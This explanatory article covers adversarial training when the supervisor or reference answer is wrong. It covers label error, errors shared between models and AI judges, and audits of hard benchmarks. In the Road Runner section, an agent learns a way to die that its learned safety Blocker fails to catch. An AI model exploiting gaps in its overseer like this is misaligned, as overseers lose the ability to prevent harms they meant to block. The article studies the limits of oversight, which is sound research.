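# Adversarially generated training cases that the supervisor cannot judge or solve

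## What does it mean for a training case to exceed its supervisor?

In adversarial training, developers try to make a machine learning system more reliable by searching for inputs on which it fails, then training it on those inputs. Ordinary training uses whatever data the developers have collected, which may contain no examples of a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. An adversarial search looks for such failures directly. The searcher can be a person trying to trick the system, a program that alters an image pixel by pixel, or a second AI model that writes hard questions.

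When the system in training, the learner, fails on a case, it cannot improve on that case until a supervisor supplies the right response. The supervisor can be a person, a group of people, a program or another AI model. It can give a label, which is a verdict on the case such as "right" or "wrong", or a demonstration, which means performing the task so that the learner can copy it. A case exceeds its supervisor when the supervisor cannot reliably give the correct label or demonstration for it.

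### The training loop

In each pass through the loop, the search proposes a case that the learner gets wrong. The supervisor labels the case or demonstrates what to do. An update then adjusts the learner's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to move its response toward the supervisor's. The search then starts again on the updated learner.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used people for most of this loop. The task was to continue a short piece of fiction without injuring any of the characters, and the learner was a classifier that scored each continuation for injury. Contractors typed a story passage and a continuation into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit the text if they believed somebody got hurt but the score was below 0.05, which the classifier treated as safe. Human labelers marked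 each submission as injurious, non-injurious or unsure, and the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data gathered so far.

This loop relies on human judgment even before the labeling step. During the search, a low score counts as a failure only if a contractor believes the passage describes an injury. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly assume that, during training, the oversight process can detect catastrophes in arbitrary new examples. They chose injuries partly because people without special training recognize them fairly easily. The assumption is reasonable for injuries in fan fiction, but developers run into trouble when they use the same loop for tasks where the assumption fails.

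### The objective contains a label, not the truth

The standard mathematical form of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

θ is the learner's parameters, x is an input from the dataset D, y is its label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the learner's output departs from y. S is the set of changes δ that the search may make to the input, such as shifting every pixel slightly. The inner maximization searches S for the change that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization trains the learner by finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change.

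The label y belongs to the original picture, and nobody checks the altered one. Copying the label is harmless as long as the change doesn't affect the true answer, and Mądry and colleagues restrict S to small changes so that the two images look alike. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that even small changes can make the copied label wrong. They treat the true label and the assigned label as separate variables and count an error wherever the two differ. Suppose a perturbation makes pictures of cats slightly ambiguous, so that the true label is "cat" with a probability of 90 percent and some other animal otherwise. A training set that labels them all "cat" then contains about one wrong label in ten.

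When the search invents whole new cases there is no old label to copy, and the supervisor has to supply one. Write s(x) for the supervisor's label on case x and t(x) for the true one. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x\in X}\; L(\theta,\, x,\, s(x))$$

where X is the set of all cases the search can reach. The true label t(x) appears nowhere in it. A small calculation shows what this does to a learner that happens to be right. Take a yes-or-no question whose true answer is "yes", and a learner that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the label, the loss is about 0.05 if the supervisor also answers "yes". If the supervisor mistakenly answers "no", the loss is about 3.0. By this measure the learner has failed badly, and the next update makes it less likely to give the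 true answer.

### Imitation learning and learning from human feedback

Most of the supervision discussed below comes from two families of methods. The first, imitation learning, trains a system to behave as an expert does. The expert supplies a dataset, typically of situations paired with the actions the expert took in them, and the learner fits a rule from situations to actions. The simplest version, behavior cloning, makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible under that rule. Its weakness, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, is that the data cover the states the expert visited and miss those that the learner's own errors produce. Interactive imitation therefore goes back to the expert for supervision at the states the learner visits. The expert need not be human. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction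 to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), a person supplied the actions for a car-racing game and a planning program supplied those for Super Mario Bros. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that an imitation learner is not generally meant to outperform its expert, and that an expert who acts poorly passes the errors on, particularly in edge cases. The expert's errors therefore matter for adversarial search, which produces edge cases.

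In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the supervisor gives verdicts instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model. Developers first train the model on answers that people wrote. Next they show people pairs of the model's own answers and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives every answer a score r. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so people choose equally scored answers equally often and prefer an answer with a two-point lead about 88 percent of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In production, developers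 repeat and revise these stages, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An AI judge can replace the human raters, but the language model may then inherit the judge's biases.

### Judging and demonstrating are different competences

The two families require different abilities from a supervisor, so a case can exceed a supervisor for one purpose and not for the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularized the modern form of RLHF, aimed to train systems on tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it. For example, hardly anyone could steer the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but most people can watch two clips of a second or two each and say which looks more like a backflip.

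In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If this holds, a supervisor can train a learner to do things the supervisor cannot do. Demonstrations do not allow this, because the demonstrator must already know how to act close to optimally.

The reason judging should be easier than producing depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes three kinds of gap between producing an answer and checking it. Factual gaps resemble the difference between remembering a name and picking it out of a list. Computational gaps occur in problems where finding a solution takes far more work than checking one, as in Sudoku. Aesthetic gaps occur when people can recognize quality they can't produce, as when a reader sees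 the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but could not write a line of it. Aesthetic judgments are hard to measure objectively, so there is little external evidence for testing a supervisor's verdict on the quality of prose.

The assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one has ordinary exceptions. Leike and colleagues concede that it fails for yes-or-no questions, since anyone who can tell whether "yes" is right could have given the answer themselves. They add that it holds again if the supervisor also demands an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. Sometimes judging is harder. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025)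 gives a more general reason: when a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than deciding whether a borderline answer is correct. The injury task is an example. Almost anyone can write a sentence in which plainly nobody gets hurt, but it is harder to decide whether "she woke on the kitchen floor" implies an injury, as a labeler must when an adversarial search produces that sentence.

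### Four situations behind a bad label

A supervisor may give a wrong or arbitrary label for several quite different reasons. In the mildest situation, the supervisor could judge the case correctly with more time, more information or better tools. A rater asked to confirm the sum of two 900-digit numbers in ten seconds can only guess, but would be reliable with a calculator. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) counts mistakes from limited time, attention or care among the tractable problems of RLHF, along with partial observability, where the rater sees only part of what happened. Preparation can also make a case easy to judge. As Wei points out, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests does nearly the same for a program.

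Casper and colleagues treat a different limit as fundamental: some examples are so hard that people judge them badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. These examples have a right answer, but the supervisor can't find it. Leike and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. A strong player labeling single moves would presumably have marked it as a mistake. In Go, the final score reveals such an error a few hours later, but most of the work people want from AI has no final score. Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let a supervisor correctly oversee systems more capable than itself. These methods try to help the supervisor judge such cases.

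Other cases are invalid because they have no right answer. A programming exercise may come with two tests that require the function to return different values, 3 and 4, for the same input. A simulated car may start so close to a wall, and so fast, that every steering command ends in a crash. A supervisor may well notice that something is wrong with such a case, but if the labeling form offers only "A is better" and "B is better", the case gets a label that looks like any other. Christiano and colleagues instead let raters mark two clips as incomparable, and left those pairs out of the data. Ziegler and colleagues let labelers answer "unsure" and counted every such passage as injurious, to keep the classifier cautious.

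Finally, competent experts may disagree about the standard itself, as therapists do over what a good answer to a person in distress should contain. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. A standard that is hard to define doesn't by itself make a case contested. Nearly everyone recognizes a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone can define precisely what makes it one. A case is contested when experts still disagree after they have all looked carefully and have all the facts. The true label t(x) then has no value until somebody picks a standard.

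### Random and systematic error

The dataset records only the label, so the learner trains on it in the same way whichever situation produced it. The effect on training depends largely on whether the supervisor's mistakes repeat. Averaging over repeated labelings reduces random error, which varies from one labeling to the next, but not systematic error, which recurs on the same kind of case. The distinction comes from the science of measurement. The vocabulary of JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the field's guides, defines random error as the component of error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, which leaves systematic error as the remaining component.

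Suppose five raters label a case by majority vote, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong about 6 percent of the time, and adding raters reduces the error further. But if the case plays on a common misconception, so that each rater has an 80 percent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 94 percent of the time, and adding raters makes the label even less reliable.

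Early RLHF modeled only benign, random errors by raters. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the comparison. This accounts for a rater who sometimes presses the wrong button, but not for one who reliably prefers the wrong clip. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can correlate across raters because of shared cognitive biases and common misconceptions. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have labeled "the aether exists" as true, and a panel twice the size would have given the same answer.

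The four situations do not correspond neatly to the two kinds of error. Hurried people make many random slips, but they also share shortcuts, such as trusting the longer or more confident answer. A supervisor that lacks the skill to judge a case may guess at random, or it may apply a rule of thumb that fails every time on that kind of case. When a case is invalid and the form has no "impossible" option, labelers may give scattered answers or fall back on a habitual default. On contested cases, the result depends on who does the labeling. One expert asked five times will probably give the same answer each time, while five experts may split three to two. A larger panel settles on whichever view is more common among the people the developers hired. Whether that counts as an error depends on the standard chosen, which collecting more labels cannot determine.

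## Why does adversarial search find the supervisor's mistakes as well as the learner's?

An adversarial search has no access to true answers, so it keeps the cases where the learner's response differs from the supervisor's label. The learner is wrong in some of these cases and the supervisor in others, but they all enter the training set as failures of the learner. The share that are actually the supervisor's mistakes depends heavily on how good the learner already is.

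### Who is wrong when the two disagree?

Take questions with a yes-or-no answer. Let s be the supervisor's error rate and l the learner's, and assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a case that defeats one of them is no more likely than any other to defeat the other. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. The supervisor alone is wrong with probability s(1 − l), and the learner alone with probability l(1 − s). The share of disagreements that are supervisor errors is therefore

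$$\frac{s(1-l)}{s(1-l)+l(1-s)}$$

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 2 percent of cases. In 10,000 cases drawn at random, a search for disagreements would find roughly the following.

| Learner's error rate | Only the learner is wrong | Only the supervisor is wrong | Supervisor's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 16% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The supervisor gets no worse from one row to the next. Its mistakes come to outnumber the learner's because the learner now makes far fewer. Once the learner's error rate falls below the supervisor's, a developer who keeps searching collects mostly wrong labels, whatever their effect on the trained model.

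A learner can become more accurate than its supervisor. A language model, for instance, has a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training on text, while its supervisor may be a tired person entering judgments in a web form.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) provides a real-world counterpart to the table. The researchers had a group of language models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the models and the label disagreed, without seeing either answer. Their counts imply that the label was wrong in 28 percent of the disagreements in the best dataset and 62 percent in the worst. This share rose with the models' confidence, and when the models assigned more than 95 percent confidence to an answer that contradicted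 the label, over two-thirds of the labels were wrong.

That last figure is a problem for a search that ranks cases by loss. Loss is highest where the label contradicts a confident learner, so the most likely label errors rank first. Image recognition had a similar problem. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models on the ImageNet photo collection and found that nearly half were not mistakes. Wrong labels can also hide real failures, as *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found in audited question sets.

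### Shared errors produce no disagreement

The supervisor's and learner's errors are usually not independent. Let s be the probability that the supervisor is wrong on a case, l the probability that the learner is wrong, and j the probability that both are. With yes-or-no labels, they give the same answer when both are wrong, so the supervisor is wrong in a fraction (s − j)/(s + l − 2j) of their disagreements.

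In the middle row of the table, s is 2 percent and l is 1 percent. Under independence, both are wrong on only 2 cases in 10,000. If the supervisor instead shares half of the learner's errors, both are wrong on 50. The search then finds 200 disagreements instead of 296, and three-quarters of them are supervisor errors. Searching harder won't find the 50 shared errors, because the search looks for disagreement and the supervisor and learner agree on those cases. If somebody sends one of them to the supervisor anyway, the supervisor will confirm the wrong answer.

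Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides each output. This works well if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program for a missile-launch decision, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Theorists traced the correlation to inputs that are hard for everyone, even when the programmers work separately.

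*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The main cause was a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, but the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

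Language models share wrong answers as well as bugs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

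Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtracted this chance agreement and still found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

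A developer who replaces human labelers with a model may therefore see fewer disagreements without having fewer errors. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. The bottom rows of the table show this underrating.

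At the extreme, two checks can share so much that they cannot disagree. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue with two checking programs that both imported the same table of status codes. If the table gave a code the wrong meaning, both programs misread that code on every input. The researchers made a second pass because the results felt thin, and found the errors by reading the source catalogue's own definitions, which neither program had used.

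### A search for hard cases raises the supervisor's error rate

The table assumes that s stays at 2 percent whichever cases the search finds. That would be reasonable if the search drew cases at random, but an adversarial search is designed to choose them selectively.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30 percent of a set of hard cases and the learner on 10 percent. Even if their errors are independent within that set, they will disagree on 34 percent of its cases, compared with about 3 percent of ordinary ones. Contractors who earn a bonus for each disagreement will soon concentrate on the hard cases, and so will a program that searches for high loss. The supervisor will be the one who is wrong in about 79 percent of the disagreements they find there. Both will be wrong on 3 percent of the hard cases, compared with 0.02 percent of ordinary ones, so inputs that are hard for both create shared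 errors even when neither copies the other.

The supervisor's share of the disagreements depends on whom the cases are hard for. If s and l are the supervisor's and learner's error rates, the odds that a disagreement is the supervisor's fault are s/(1 − s) divided by l/(1 − l). If the search raises both parties' odds of error by the same factor, the supervisor's share stays the same, although the number of wrong labels per case searched goes up. If the search finds cases that are hard for the learner and easy for the supervisor, the share falls, and adversarial training works as its designers intended. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for such cases when they trained their injury classifier.

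*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) studied how the cases change as the learner gets stronger. The researchers paid people to write questions about a short passage, mark the answer in the text, and keep trying until a reading-comprehension model got one wrong. They did this with three models of increasing strength. Three other people then tried each question in the held-out sets, and it counted as answerable if at least one of them matched the writer's answer. The answerable share fell from 88 percent with the weakest model to 85 and then 83 percent with the strongest. The score of one of these three people, chosen at random and measured by word overlap with the writer's answer, fell from 78.5 to 73.7.

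This is what we would expect if s rises with the learner's strength, but it doesn't measure s. A mismatch can mean that the writer marked the wrong answer, or that the writer was right and the validators, who were not experts, found the question too hard. Bartolo and colleagues say that stronger models make question difficulty and data quality harder to tell apart. Both possibilities are a problem for training, because even if the question is merely hard, people like the validators are no longer fit to check its label.

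### The search can change the right answer

In the examples so far, the supervisor at least looked at the case. In image recognition, the altered image instead gets the original's label, on the assumption that a small alteration doesn't change the right answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) challenged that assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They worked with small images of handwritten digits and with models designed to keep the same answer under any alteration within a set limit. Then they looked for alterations within that limit that turn one digit into another. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but the models still classify it as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that the model's answer stays the same even though the right answer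 has changed. The change in the right answer is much clearer here than in Dong and colleagues' cat images, which are slightly ambiguous.

A mathematical proof guaranteed that one of the models would give the original label for 87 percent of the test images, however anyone altered them, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A member of the team edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and 40 people classified the results along with other images. For 88 percent of the edited digits, at least 70 percent of the people who saw them agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with the human reading on 12 percent of the 50. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the model gives the label copied from the original image, whether or not the edited image still shows that digit.

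Models that had learned to ignore larger alterations agreed with people less often on these images, and every robust model did worse than an ordinary network with no adversarial training.

Choosing a tighter limit helps to some extent, but Tramèr and colleagues found some excess invariance even in models trained with conservative limits. They also prove that a general rule for "small enough" would be at least as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If a measure of distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could label any new image correctly by its nearest neighbor and would not need the supervisor.

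The digits are a toy problem, chosen because strongly robust models existed for nothing else at the time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem in small color photographs. Their best network failed on 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three team members and GPT-4 then classified those images, and from their answers the team judged that 727 no longer recognizably showed the labeled object. Some of the 727 showed nothing clear, but in 39 percent of them most of the human raters gave the same "wrong" answer as the network, often because the picture now plainly showed something else. So in more than a quarter of this very robust network's apparent failures, the original label no longer fit the image. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three human raters, all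 from one team. These images came from testing, but preliminary results in the same paper suggest that attacks used during training produce such images too.

Text has the same problem, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark, had five people label each altered text that reached human review, and kept a text only if at least four of them chose the original label. Filtering removed roughly 85 to 98 percent of the texts most attacks produced, though the meaning had not changed in all of them.

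### The search can mislead the supervisor too

Replacing outdated labels with fresh ones works if the person who gives them can't be fooled by the same trick as the learner.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that a group of ten neural networks would mistake, say, a cat for a dog. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the picture roughly as the human eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and asked which of two animals or vegetables they had seen.

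People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones. Any interference makes a picture harder to read, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same alteration flipped upside down, which has nearly the same statistics but hardly affects the networks. People did better on these, although the difference was weaker for spiders and snakes than for pets and vegetables. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane altered toward "dog". They picked the targeted animal more often than chance, which shows that the alteration was pushing their perception in the direction computed for the networks.

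Elsayed and colleagues argue that the true class had not changed, because people with no time limit generally still saw the original object. If so, the copied label is right for the briefly shown photographs, and a fresh label from a hurried person may be wrong. The altered digits need fresh human labels because their copied labels are wrong, so a developer can't rely on a fixed policy of always or never relabeling. A hurried label can also agree with the learner's wrong answer, and the search then finds no disagreement and drops a real failure.

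Labeling jobs give people more than 63 milliseconds per picture, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary raters would misjudge such images. It does show that a search aimed only at fooling a machine can also produce errors in people. Testing whether such images fool people who have more time would be harder, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, because researchers would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

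### The Road Runner experiment

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, ran into several of these problems in a video game. In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. The researchers counted dying on the first level as a catastrophe that the game-playing agent had to avoid even while it was learning. For about the first four and a half hours, a person watched the game in slow motion, blocked any action that was about to get the bird killed, and substituted a safe one. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, on the record of blocked and permitted actions. The Blocker took over from the person, and the agent played on at full speed. The Blocker had therefore learned from the human labels and now supervised the agent.

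The scoring rules created an adversarial search, although nobody had set one up. If the bird dies at the right moment, it goes back to repeat part of the first level, where an unskilled agent earns more points than on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favored any way of dying that the Blocker failed to block.

Deaths were rare for the first 16 million frames, but then the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. In the videos, the researchers saw the bird run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looks quite different from the others in the game, which they presume is why the Blocker failed to recognize the danger.

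They went back to the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels. After retraining, the death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, but the agent still died once in every 10,000 frames. An agent with no oversight had a death rate of 0.005 per frame.

The evidence doesn't quite show that the agent found the humans' labeling mistakes. A Blocker can fail because a person marked a deadly action as safe and the Blocker learned the mistake, which is label error. It can also fail because the labels were right but it extended them wrongly to a position unlike anything in its training data, which is generalization error. The trick in the corner looks like generalization error, and Saunders and colleagues don't report that the mislabeled frames showed that corner. The improvement after relabeling suggests that label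 error mattered too, but it's hard to say how much, because they report no comparison with a Blocker retrained on the uncorrected labels. Rechecking old frames repairs only label error, so fixing generalization error requires new labels in the places the agent has learned to reach.

This was an easy test of the supervisor. Two of the researchers supervised, and they had chosen catastrophes that a person can see coming without any skill at the game. Adversarial search does no harm if there are no mistakes it can find. In Pong, where the forbidden zone was the bottom of the screen, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even with an agent previously trained to seek them out.

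The researchers cleaned the labels partly by reviewing whole episodes and partly by looking for frames where the trained Blocker disagreed with the human label. The second method takes advantage of the selection effect, because if disagreements are rich in supervisor errors, checking them is a good way to find those errors. But it would have missed any frame where the Blocker had learned the person's mistake, since the Blocker would have agreed with the label.

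## How often are the answers wrong in question sets chosen to defeat models?

The best measurements of this effect come from benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. People who build a hard benchmark look for questions that current models get wrong, much as an adversarial trainer does. Each question's writer acts as the supervisor by supplying the reference answer, the one scored as correct. Several groups have since checked these answers.

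### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI assembled it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Specialists submitted questions with answers and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organizers tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models gave the question writer's answer. About 70,000 attempts yielded some 13,000 questions that passed this filter. These went through two rounds of human review, but reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

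A question is more likely to pass this filter if its reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers, and no model made the same mistake as the question's author. All 3,500 would pass, making up 27 percent of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. Reviewers would then have to catch these errors, often in questions that take an expert far longer than five minutes to solve.

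In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, estimated that 29 percent (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that directly conflict with peer-reviewed evidence. It used human review and AI analysis to make the estimate, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter.

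Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disputed about 18 percent of the biology, chemistry and health questions and 15.4 percent of questions across all subjects. Much of the gap between 18 and 29 percent comes from how disputed questions are counted. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the 18 percent rises to 25. Phan and colleagues consider that rule close to FutureHouse's. The two reviews also covered somewhat different questions and applied different standards. An answer that conflicts with a published paper can still be right, since papers contain errors.

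Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged the question, the reference answer and the worked solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up 73 percent of the exam, but not all of their questions are known to be wrong. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and many questions are uncertain because the team lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

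The models' scores allow a better estimate. On text-only questions where the team had changed the question or the reference answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 52 percent. On all text-only questions, it rose from 33 to 43 percent. If scores on the untouched questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about 26 percent of the set, because a 38-point gain on them raised overall accuracy by 10 points. The same calculation gives the same share for four of the other six models with reported scores, and 24 and 29 percent for the remaining two. This share includes some changes that only repaired notation, and it leaves out any errors among the uncertain questions.

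Most of the faulty answers were incorrect, not vague or incomplete. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the larger model accepts a proposal if the two models are identical. The reference answer was "less than always", because hardware introduces small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", as the algorithm's acceptance rule implies. The question's author evidently knew a lot about the subject, and a reviewer with five minutes might well have found the original explanation impressive.

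Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation and uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, in its current index.

### Programming problems with tests

In programming benchmarks, the supervisor is usually a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and it solves the problem if its own repair passes tests it can't see. The set is called "Verified" because in 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500 that seemed sound.

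In February 2026, OpenAI rechecked the 138 problems in the set that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required particular implementation details and therefore rejected working repairs. Another 18.8 percent had tests for behavior that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1 percent had assorted other faults.

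One problem required a tool that reads type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Three reviewers may have missed such faults partly because the original repair passes the tests. The fault shows only when somebody writes a different repair that also works, and a model that attempts the problem 64 times produces many of these.

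OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later found similar faults in it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these under human supervision, and a researcher made the final judgments, counting 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. A review by software engineers, with five assigned to each task, counted 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share may be higher.

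### Physics problems that models outgrew

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Yale, examined a much stronger learner, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The team selected the questions from four physics collections that the model had failed on every attempt. Faculty members and graduate researchers then reviewed each failure in their own subfield. In some cases the question or reference answer was faulty. In others both were fine and the model was right, but the grading program marked its answer wrong.

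| Question set | Failures examined | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer marked wrong | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Only 12 of these 250 failures, about 5 percent, counted as the model's own. In PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the main cause was the grading program. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same value. An adversarial trainer who used these failures without first checking them would mostly teach the model to abandon correct answers, or to give specific answers to questions that don't determine one.

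The 5 percent figure probably understates the model's errors slightly. Reviewers checked the question and reference answer first and gave each case a single label, so when the question was faulty they recorded only that, even if the model's physics was also wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which a world expert could typically finish in about a day or less. The supervisors were specialists answering questions they had written themselves. The researchers did not discard problems that models could solve. With web search and other tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. It had initially appeared to fail several more, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every one of these cases, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

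Chandra and colleagues give no exact count, but even if "several" means only three, the experts were responsible for three of the four disagreements, as one would expect once the learner is more accurate than its supervisor. The one problem Astra still failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question.

The recheck started from apparent failures, so it would have missed any mistake that Astra shared with an expert. Such mistakes are possible because some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. A model's objection doesn't prove an error either, since Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible in a separate run without internet access.

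### Do the errors concentrate among the failures?

We can't tell from a high error rate among failed questions whether they have more errors than the rest. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified doesn't allow that comparison, because the engineers did not review the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably.

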